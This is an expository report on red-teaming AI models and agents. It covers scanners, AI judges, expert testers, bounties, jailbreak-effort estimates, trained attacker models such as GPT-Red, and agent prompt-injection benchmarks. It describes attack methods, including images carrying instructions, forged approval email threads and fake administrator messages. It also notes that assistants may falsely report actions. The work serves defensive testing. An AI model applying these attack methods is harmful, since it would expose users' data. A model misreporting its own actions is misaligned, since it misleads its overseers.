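OWASP advises sending attacks through the same interface as real users or data, with the live system's model version, prompts, tools and permissions. If the engineer connects the scanner directly to the supplier's model, the attacks bypass the company's filters. The scan may then report failures that a filter would have stopped, and it will miss faults in the filters themselves. If the filter's log stays empty while the scanner sends hundreds of well-known attacks, the scanner is probably bypassing the filter.

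A scan can also make the assistant look much safer than it is. A request limit may block the scanner after the first few minutes, so that most of the attacks never reach the assistant, and the tool or the engineer may count the resulting errors as passes. The report should therefore list errors separately.

Some controls need to be tested without the model. OWASP recommends sending forbidden commands directly to the part of the system that checks permissions. For the email assistant, the engineer could submit a command to export the customer list and see whether the mail system rejects it. If only the system prompt forbids the export, a successful prompt injection could bypass that rule.

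### Choosing and checking the judge

The simplest judges search for words or patterns. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, recalls that early versions of PyRIT looked for a password in the answer, or for the word "Sorry" as evidence of a refusal. Such judges are fast, consistent and work well for finding an exact secret. But a search for "Sorry" can mistake an answer for a refusal when the model apologises and then gives the harmful content.

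Pattern judges also raise false alarms. One of OWASP's examples asks for a person's phone number and treats any series of digits in the answer as a leak. An email assistant that replied with an invoice number would fail this test. A poor pattern judge usually fails many harmless answers that all contain the same word or format, so the engineer should read some of the answers before reporting a rate.

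AI judges understand more, but Song found that they could mistake an off-topic or merely dangerous-sounding answer for a harmful one, and could miss harmful content behind disclaimers and polite wording. They also need to be given the rules. In Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives*, the description "a company chatbot for employees" is too vague for the judge to tell which information an employee may see.

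A false alarm can hide a real weakness. PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack as soon as the judge marks it successful, so a wrong verdict stops the attack before it has had a chance to work. The engineer should restart any attack that ended in a false alarm.

Developers have begun to measure their judges. Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months grading several hundred answers by hand, and PyRIT users can compare a judge's verdicts with theirs. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* uses precision (the share of flagged answers that are real failures), recall (the share of real failures that the judge flags) and a score that combines them:

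F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 above 0.8 counts as excellent, but the score depends on how common real failures are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. On a test set of 500 failures and 500 safe answers, it flags 450 failures and 25 safe answers, for an F1 of about 0.92. In a scan of the email assistant with 20 failures among 1,000 answers, the same judge flags 18 failures and 49 safe answers. Its F1 falls to about 0.41, and almost three-quarters of its alarms are false.

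For a strong system, a person should check every answer the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. When the harm is an action, checking whether the system took it is more reliable than reading the answer, because an assistant may write that it sent an email when it didn't, or send one without mentioning it.

### Regression testing, breadth and tuning to the tool

Open-source tools are most useful for regression testing, which checks whether a change has brought back an old weakness. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* explains how to run tests automatically whenever developers change the software, or on a schedule such as every night. Promptfoo can repeat saved attacks, which makes two versions of the assistant comparable, or generate new ones, which may find weaknesses that the saved attacks missed.

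The email company could run a small saved set of attacks after every change to the system prompt and a full scan with new attacks each week. It should also run the full scan before launch and whenever the supplier updates the model. A small change in the total, such as two successful attacks in 100 one week and four the next, could easily be chance. But if an attack that failed 20 times in a row before a change now works repeatedly, the change has probably weakened the assistant.

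Promptfoo's sample script for ordinary quality tests automatically rejects a build if fewer than 95% of the tests pass. If the company applied the same rule to 400 security tests, it could release an assistant that failed 20 of them, including one in which it leaked the customer list. It would be safer to block the release after any confirmed leak and use a percentage only for minor failures.

The other main strength of these tools is their breadth. A specialist who concentrates on the customer list may never check whether the assistant reveals its system prompt, signs contracts or follows instructions in another language. A scanner can test for all of these overnight and save every prompt and answer for someone to examine later.

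Frequent scans can also lead developers to tune the assistant to the tool. Because the attacks are public, a developer under pressure to fix a failed build can add a filter rule for a probe's exact wording, which improves the score without fixing the weakness. F5's results for Qwen3Guard show how large the gap in performance between public and new attacks can be, but not what caused it.

The clearest sign of tuning is that the assistant gets better at resisting the tool's attacks but no better at resisting newly written ones. To detect this, the engineer can keep a third of the custom attacks hidden from the developers and run them only before major releases. Once the developers have seen a hidden attack, the engineer needs to move it to the regression set and write a replacement.

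## Testing with proprietary techniques and expert attackers

A scanner can send only attacks that somebody has written or a model composes for it. The competitor's hired team would start with those and then try proprietary techniques, which are methods that nobody has published. The people who have such techniques include developers' red teams, security firms, government institutes and some gifted individuals.

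Hostile groups presumably hold proprietary techniques too, although outsiders rarely learn which. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic revealed in November 2025, in which hackers backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations. The case shows that such groups can get a model's help, but not whether they needed a proprietary technique to get it.

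### Why the plan buys skill

A test plan cannot list attackers' private techniques, because a defender who knew them would fix the weaknesses they exploit. Experts also invent many attacks only after seeing how the target responds. The plan therefore specifies the testers, their time and their access instead of the attacks. It assumes that capable testers will find the same weaknesses as capable criminals, or equally serious ones.

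OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, did find jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Those jailbreaks may not have met the criteria, or the firms may have tested after the fixes. Either way, the four firms' results alone would have given OpenAI an incomplete account of the model's vulnerabilities.

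According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That is good evidence about one expert's technique, but it doesn't help much in predicting how the model will fare against a technique Anthropic has never seen.

### What experts do differently

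Expert attacks are often simple. Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's gradients, and sometimes better. One model that accepts images usually refused harmful requests typed in the text box but often complied when the instructions appeared inside a picture. The testers had to think of using a picture, but they needed no special algorithm.

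Experts also combine small weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions an application had. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A scanner might have reported the first step as a minor leak without finding that it could lead to the extraction of user data.

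Part of the skill is deciding which attacks to leave out. Bullwinkel and colleagues skip those the target is too limited to understand, such as encoded text sent to a small model that can't decode it. They start from the harm and work backwards to the routes an attacker could take. Specialists testing the email assistant would start with the customer list and look for every way its contents could leave the company, which might lead them to calendar invitations or automatic replies that no tool's default settings cover.

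### Five ways to buy expert effort

A company can employ experts as staff, hire them on contract, work with a government institute, offer a bounty or sponsor a contest. The last two columns of the table below are inferences from what each arrangement rewards.

| Arrangement | What the buyer pays for | What it encourages | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Salaries | Early tests and deep knowledge of the product | Colleagues press for a quick release |
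| Outside experts | Days of work or a fixed project | A thorough search and a usable report | The wish for repeat business softens the findings |
| Government institute | Mostly its own staff's time, to support the tests | Tests across several developers | The institute chooses whom it tests |
| Bounty | Attacks that work | Concentration on the stated goal | People give up on a hard target, or keep a good method for a better offer |
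| Public contest | Prizes and the organiser's work | Many people and varied ideas | Contestants go for the easiest points |

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and its product teams develop the fixes, so no tester has to judge their own fix. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends internal teams for early work and for cases where legal or intellectual property concerns rule out outsiders. It describes external testers as valuable for their specialist knowledge and for reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

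Conflicts of interest can return when the same outside testers are hired every year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents its long relationships with four private firms as an advantage, because their testers already know the safeguards. But these testers also have an interest in keeping the client, and they may look first where they found problems last time. A buyer can offset this by adding one new tester to each round. Microsoft recruits more widely through its External Red Team Alliance, which includes universities, researchers and regional experts, as Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

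The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a government tester. OpenAI says its work with the institute on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continues between launches, so the testers are less constrained by release dates. The institute says its joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. But the collaborations are voluntary, so a developer that disliked the findings could presumably end them. The email company can't hire the institute, but it can check what the institute found in its supplier's model.

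A bounty costs little if nobody succeeds, but the sponsor can't easily tell a strong defence from a lack of interest. Some participants may also be using the programme for something other than red teaming, so for the bounty on its newer safeguards, Anthropic counted queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

Contests attract more people and give them a deadline. Gray Swan relaunched its public Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. An earlier challenge, whose sponsors included AI developers, offered $171,800. Sponsors have an interest in how strictly the judges score attacks on their own models, so Gray Swan had UK AISI calibrate the automated judge and review every appeal by hand.

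Contestants may be getting harder to find. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, because contestants have to set up web pages, files and tools. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from any field could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena includes training challenges and a route into paid testing.

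For the email assistant, an outside firm is probably the best choice. A bounty or contest would need a public copy of the system with invented customers, and few strangers would learn the details of one company's mailbox for a modest prize. The firm can work in private for six weeks, with the in-house engineer available to reset the test mailbox.

### How many hours experts have needed

Anthropic's bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers, models that filter Claude's inputs and outputs, is one of the best-documented measurements of expert effort. The company ran it through HackerOne, a firm that organises such programmes. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single one that would draw detailed answers from a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI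 judge graded the answers against a rubric, and no participant found a universal jailbreak.

To estimate the effort, Anthropic divided the usage logs into fixed-length blocks and calibrated the count with a survey of active participants' self-reported hours. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. According to the paper, the self-reported hours may make the estimate too high.

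Three specialists working 40 hours a week for six weeks put in 720 hours, so the bounty represents about six and a half such teams. The lack of a universal jailbreak is still less conclusive than that figure suggests. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 4,720 hours without one would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of roughly one every 1,600 hours. At that rate, a team with 720 hours would have a better than one-in-three chance of finding one. The constant rate is a crude assumption, because many of the bounty's hours went to people learning the system, and one excellent tester may achieve more in a week than a hundred average ones.

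Anthropic followed the bounty with a public challenge in February 2025 to get answers to eight questions from a revised version of the system. After an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The revised classifiers refused fewer harmless requests than the earlier ones, so the two tests did not measure the same defence. Still, the challenge showed within weeks that the bounty's result did not prove this kind of safeguard had no universal jailbreak.

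UK AISI measures effort by how long its own experts take to succeed. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the time to jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released within about six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, presumably the same comparison. The institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

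The time needed to jailbreak a model applies only to the kind of harm tested. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, put it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Capability benchmark scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so buyers can't assume that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak. Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to developers' investment in safeguards.

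More recent figures are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. In July OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing so far, often within hours, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Because the models, domains and access all differ, we can't conclude from the similar figures that safeguards have stopped improving.

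The GPT-5.6 result illustrates what expert testing adds. FAR.AI ran 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly using public techniques, and none was a universal jailbreak. The institute's experts could revise their attacks and had grey-box access, a partial view of the internals that included the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. A real attacker would see none of that and would need longer, though nobody has published how much longer. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

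An expert's hour may also include a lot of automated work. The Star describes the British team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another AI system until its safeguards failed. An attacker can try far more prompts in six hours with such software than in six hours of typing, so a report should list the tools as well as the time.

Other recent system cards make the effort harder to judge. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 states that testing by the four firms lasted more than a month, but that could mean one person working part-time or a large team. The card for GPT-6 Astra gives neither the duration nor the hours worked for the firms' search, which found nothing. The cards also describe different criteria. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak had to produce forbidden output on several examples before OpenAI tested it on longer tasks, while the Astra card counts only jailbreaks that passed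 a check on severity. The stricter criterion may explain part of the change from some findings to none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 similarly opens by reporting that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This finding is informative only if readers also know the definition of "critical" and how many hours people spent looking.

These results also stop applying when the model changes. OpenAI tightened the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol after seeing them become less resistant to jailbreaks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A customer who had relied on the four firms' clean result for GPT-6 Astra would have needed new tests two months later.

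### Writing the specification

A contract that asks for "expert red teaming" leaves the seller to decide what that means. The specification below would fit the email assistant.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goals | The 20 things an outsider might want, with the customer list first |
| Skills | Three people: one who has broken an AI agent before, one who knows email fraud, one who can write software |
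| Time | 720 hours, logged by person and goal, with learning time listed separately |
| Access | Weeks 1–4: email to a test copy only. Weeks 5–6: also the system prompt and a description of the filters |
| Success | An invented customer record reaches an outside mailbox. The team then repeats the attack 20 times |
| Pay | $75,000 in fees, plus $750 for the first success on each goal |
| Records | Every attempt, including failures, with times, tools and full text |

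The skills entry should require evidence, such as earlier findings, because job titles are a poor guide to this kind of ability. Ahmad and colleagues advise choosing testers to suit the questions the developer wants answered. OpenAI prioritized natural scientists and security experts for GPT-4, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more priority to people who understood misinformation and bias.

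Because the access is split, the first four weeks show what an outsider can do, and the last two show whether the defence depends on secrecy. The team should report the two sets of results separately, since a success in week six doesn't prove that an outsider would have managed it.

Testers sometimes need a version of the target with some safeguards off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers disabled and another with no biological safeguards at all. In a test about evading screening, an early version without classifiers rarely refused requests, while the model with full production safeguards refused them all. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.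 For the interface, Ahmad and colleagues recommend programmatic access for scripted attacks and the real product for tests of how people will use it.

The success criterion needs the most care, because a small change to it can change the test result even when the model stays the same. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an answer counts as a successful jailbreak if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. If the unguarded model scores 80 points, 40 are enough. If Anthropic had required three-quarters, the answer would have needed 60, and some successes would have counted as failures.

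Oathout and colleagues, whose company, Scale AI, sells red teaming, want the list of what to test and the scoring rules written down before testing starts. Their graders rate the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer makes any request look malicious. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. They rate a working vulnerability scanner as a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a victim. They also score the conversation as a whole, to catch an attacker who collects a tool in three harmless-looking pieces.

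The way the company pays testers affects whether they keep working on a hard goal. A flat fee gives them little reason to continue after the first few successes, and paying only for successes would push them towards the easy goals. The mix of fee and bonuses in the table pays for honest work that finds nothing and still rewards persistence. It costs at most $90,000, the same as the assumed attacker's budget. If the customer list turns out to be the hardest goal, the company should move some of the bonus money to it.

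### Specifications matched to stronger adversaries

Most buyers write such specifications from scratch. Gekker and colleagues propose shared specifications for top-tier red teaming, calibrated to attackers from OC3 to OC5 on RAND's scale. The proposal covers both AI systems and the infrastructure around them, so it suits a developer worried about model theft better than a company worried about one mailbox.

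A firm could imitate an insider at OC3 by giving its testers an employee's account, but it could not match the people and money behind an OC5 operation. A specification for OC5 would probably have to make up for this by giving testers a head start, such as source code, stolen passwords or a foothold inside the network. The test would measure how far they get from there, and readers of the result would need to know how much help the testers were given.

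The experts ranked these specifications second for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the ten most important priorities, so they seem to have considered them good value more than urgent. The paper discloses in detail that three of its authors have a conflict of interest in recommending them. They work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI developers and governments and could profit from such standards. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias in the methods and conclusions. A shared specification would still be useful, but buyers should have a say in it, or it may end up describing whatever the largest sellers already do.

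### When nobody else can repeat the test

Expert results are hard to check because the methods often stay secret. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and a firm that has spent months on a technique wants to use it for the next client. Vetted participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI's public account of its GPT-5.6 safeguards summarizes an internal report and omits details that attackers could use. The Star's account of the chatbot that gave way after thousands of prompts doesn't name the system.

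Keeping attack techniques secret limits how others can use the results. If one firm needs six hours to break a model and another needs sixty to break a rival model, an outsider can't tell whether the second model is stronger or the second firm is worse at breaking models. A customer also can't tell whether the attack would work on its own product, or whether a fix removed the weakness or only blocked one form of it.

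Several partial remedies exist, and none requires publishing the attack. The easiest is to describe the rest of the testing. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which version people tested and when, what the testers looked for, and their backgrounds. SecureBio dates each step of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, from first access on 26 October 2026 to the final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. These dates show that the testers had 18 days, and only a week with the updated versions of the model.

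Using the same testers also makes results easier to compare. UK AISI's 40-fold difference is informative even though the attacks are secret, because the same institute measured both models. The figure is more useful for comparing the models than for forecasting how long a criminal would take, and the comparison is valid only if the team did not improve much between the two tests.

A trusted party can also keep a private set of attacks and run it on many models. Gray Swan turned attacks from its 2026 contests into a benchmark of 1,810 prompt injections. OpenAI reports that the estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. Both models faced the same attacks, so the improvement is easier to trust than one inferred from two unrelated expert reports. But the attacks were fixed before Astra's release, so the test shows how Astra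 handles existing expert attacks and may understate what experts could do with new ones written against it.

Finally, secrecy can be temporary. Software researchers commonly report a flaw to the vendor in private, wait for a fix and then publish, and UK AISI has worked on adapting that practice to safeguard bypasses. The practice suits AI less well because a fix for one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, whereas a vendor can usually correct a flawed line of code. Open-weight models already on people's computers also never receive the fix. Researchers may therefore have to withhold a jailbreak's exact text permanently and publish only the kind of weakness they found.

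The email company can verify the firm's findings more easily than the public can, because it is the client. Its contract should require the firm to hand over the full text of every successful attack, even if the firm keeps the software that helped produce it. The engineer needs the text to repeat and verify each finding, check the fix and add the attack to the regression set.

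## Testing with attacks generated by AI

The outside firm's specialists write an email, watch what the assistant does with it and rewrite it. A language model can do this hundreds of times overnight. A model that hasn't been trained for this may repeat itself or refuse, but a specially trained one can find attacks that people missed.

### The attacker, the target and the judge

Most AI-generated attacks come from a loop. Suppose the goal is to obtain the customer list. The attacker model writes an email, and the target (here a test copy of the assistant) reads it and acts. A judge scores the result. The attacker model receives the score, and often the target's response, and writes a new email. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the attempts run out.

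Revising an attack means working out why the last one failed and writing a better one. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested who should do each job, using the same underlying model in every role. When separate sessions of the model did both jobs, 57.3% of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 63.2% when the target explained the failure, in the session where it had just happened, and a separate attacker received the explanation. It fell to 46.2% when the target also wrote the next attack.

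The target gives useful explanations because its session still contains the data it read and, in some set-ups, its reasoning. A company can question its own assistant this way, but an outsider who sends it emails cannot.

The choice of judge inside the loop may have little effect on the measured success rate. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge. The share of goals reached within 25 attempts hardly changed, because a separate, neutral judge checked every attempt afterwards. A better judge in the loop only helped to pick the best single attempt. A company can therefore use a cheap judge during the search, as long as false alarms don't end the loop early and a reliable judge reviews all the attempts later.

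### From rewording to trained attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one model write test requests for another, a task human annotators had previously done. Today's AI attackers fall into three grades.

| Grade | What the model does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Rewrites an attack once, without seeing how the target responds | Any model that will write the text |
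| Search | Revises its attacks according to the target's responses | Many queries to the target or a copy of it |
| Trained attacker or research agent | Has learned to attack through training, or devises methods that work on new targets | Large-scale training, or a capable agent with time to experiment |

Rewording produces many static attacks. They are useful against filters that recognise exact wording, but a test that uses only these attacks leaves out everything an attacker could learn from the target.

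A search can be simple to set up. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four ordinary reasoning models only a page of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The attacking models pursued 70 harmful requests, and the study counted an attack as a success only if the answer received the highest harm score.

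The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings succeeded. Rates for single attackers ranged from 12.86% for Qwen3 235B to 90% for DeepSeek-R1, and these also appear to combine results from all nine targets. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers together succeeded on only two requests. A company that tests one assistant with one attacker should not expect a rate close to 97%.

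Training an attacker takes much more work. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method for training attackers to be both varied and effective. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company tested its browser agent with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

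*Claudini* (2026) reports that research agents with white-box access have also improved on more than 30 published attack algorithms, mostly by recombining them. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an agent searches for attack ideas that work more than once. The researchers then freeze the ideas and allow one attack on each new task, so that a success shows the idea is reusable.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

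OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company announced in July 2026, is the best-documented trained attacker. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned to attack by playing against several defender models that were learning at the same time. Each round of this self-play, as *GPT-Red* describes it, went roughly as follows:

1. The system picked a defender and an ordinary task for it, such as searching the web or reading email.
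2. It chose a place for the attack and a harmful goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tried attacks on the defender, revised them and submitted one. The practice attempts did not count.
4. Automatic checks looked for violations of the rules. An invalid attack earned nothing.
5. The defender met the submitted attack and carried on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earned a reward if it achieved the harmful goal. The defender earned one for resisting and for finishing its original task.
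7. Both models learned from the result.

Each defender had to finish its task, so it could not win by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

In prompt injection tasks, GPT-Red could change only one tool response, such as the text of an email or a search result, or a few unimportant files. It could not change the user's instruction files or how a tool worked. Some tasks also limited the attack's length or format. For jailbreaks, OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and merely asked the defender to translate it, because the answer would give a real user nothing new.

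GPT-Red had access to more information than most real attackers do. It usually received the user's latest message and the text it was about to replace. After a practice attempt, it sometimes received a full record of what the defender had done, and often the probabilities the defender had assigned to its words.

OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did on the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. Few attackers could afford that much, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

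### What GPT-Red found, and how OpenAI used it

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection, none of which it had trained on. The *GPT-Red* announcement reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could practise on the defender. Part of GPT-Red's lead over the contestants therefore comes from practice, and the rest from training.

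A test on a real system put GPT-Red in a position closer to an outsider's. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the live agent with a message that seemed to come from a trusted administrator, and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The email company's hired team would work in much the same way if it built an imitation of the assistant to practise on.

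OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make other models more robust. It included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training and had used earlier versions on previous models. For one test, OpenAI sorted a set of attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also held back whole types of task, such as coding.

Resistance to attacks improved greatly, but the figures vary with the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind a user types. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one hard type of direct injection, text that imitates the target's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On the held-back sets of indirect attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89%. An email assistant faces indirect attacks, so an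 owner who relied on the 0.05% figure would be far too confident.

GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images. That may help explain why the UK AI Security Institute's experts could still find universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

### Agents that run the whole test

Other systems automate the tester's work as well as the attack. The security company Dreadnode built an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses attacks, runs them, scores the answers and writes a report. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test of Meta's Llama Scout in which one operator gave the agent 68 goals and wrote no code. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, making 7,727 tries in total.

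The paper reports an attack success rate of about 85%, but its table lists only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The 85% figure seems to come from dividing the 573 "findings" by the number of attacks. If so, it includes 152 low-severity findings that the table lists as refusals. Buyers of such a report should ask which outcomes the success rate includes.

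The speed is more convincing than the success rate, because Llama Scout is a mid-sized open-weight model from April 2025 and the success rate is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a current frontier model. The developers also expect a full assessment to take days.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use tools. They built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 fields of work. Their benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 contain attacks. An AI attacker with a library of more than 200 strategies wrote these attacks and had up to ten rounds to improve each one against an agent based on GPT-5.1. The researchers kept attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged on other agents.

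| Agent software | Model | Success of indirect attacks | Success of direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |

In the indirect attacks, an outsider plants the instructions, while in the direct ones the user is the attacker. Almost every agent refused when the researchers asked for the harmful actions without using an attack method, so nearly all of these successes are due to the attack methods.

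In the two GPT-5.2 rows, the same model resisted considerably more attacks in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's software. This supports testing the email assistant as a whole instead of relying on a test of its model. Agents also did worse in services such as email and calendars than in finance. In one successful attack, a forged email thread made it look as if the user had already approved sending confidential data out.

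DTap's figures measure how well attacks transfer from one agent to others. An attacker who revised the attacks for each agent would probably do better, so the low figures in the table are less reassuring than they look. Agents that resemble the GPT-5.1 agent may also look worse than they should, because the researchers selected attacks that had beaten it.

### The capability gap

A stronger attacker model should find more attacks, and a stronger target model should resist more. Panfilov and colleagues measured both effects across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used four known search methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They first retrained the attacker models to remove their safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't distort the results.

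They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The median trend across the targets was:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

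If attacker and target both score 60%, the gap is zero and the formula predicts success on about 31% of requests. If the target scores 80% instead, the prediction falls to about 8%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, it rises to about 71%. These predictions are for an average target, and real targets differ. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores suggest, and were left out of the median trend. The researchers suspect heavy safety training explains their resistance.

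Later evidence supports this finding's claim about attackers better than its claim about targets. In Kurakin and colleagues' test of Gemini 4 Argon, only the strongest of four attacking models succeeded, which fits the claim about attackers. The claim about targets fits less well with the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which a model's capability explained little of its resistance to experts.

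Exam scores also don't reflect the effect of training a model to attack. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 began with the same weights, yet GPT-Red found far more attacks. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that trained attackers with only a billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limit of exam scores, but point out that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. GPT-Red may be less prone to this problem because it trained against many defenders.

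A generally capable model can still be a poor attacker. Qwen3 235B was a large reasoning model, but it was by far the worst attacker in Hagendorff and colleagues' test because its messages kept revealing the purpose of the attack to the targets. Panfilov and colleagues found that scores in social science subjects, such as psychology, correlated more strongly with attack success than scores in science and mathematics. They suggest that persuasion may be part of the skill, though the correlation can't prove it.

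### A level that rises with each release

Published attacks become less effective as developers patch them, but AI-generated attacks tend to get stronger because each new model can also serve as an attacker. An assistant left unchanged for a year can therefore become easier to attack. For example, if the assistant's model scores 80% and the best attacker that criminals can run scores 60%, the formula predicts a success rate of 8%. When an open-weight model that scores 80% appears, the predicted rate rises to 31%.

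Moving to a newer model may restore the gap, but only if its safeguards are also good. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to test how well a new model attacks other models before releasing it, and to re-examine deployed systems when a much stronger open-weight model comes out. For the same reason, a test report should give the attacker model's version.

At this level, AI also makes up for skills that novices lack. Hagendorff and colleagues' set-up needs no technical expertise beyond giving a model its instructions. Dheekonda acknowledges in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that people can now combine and run attacks with less scripting skill than before.

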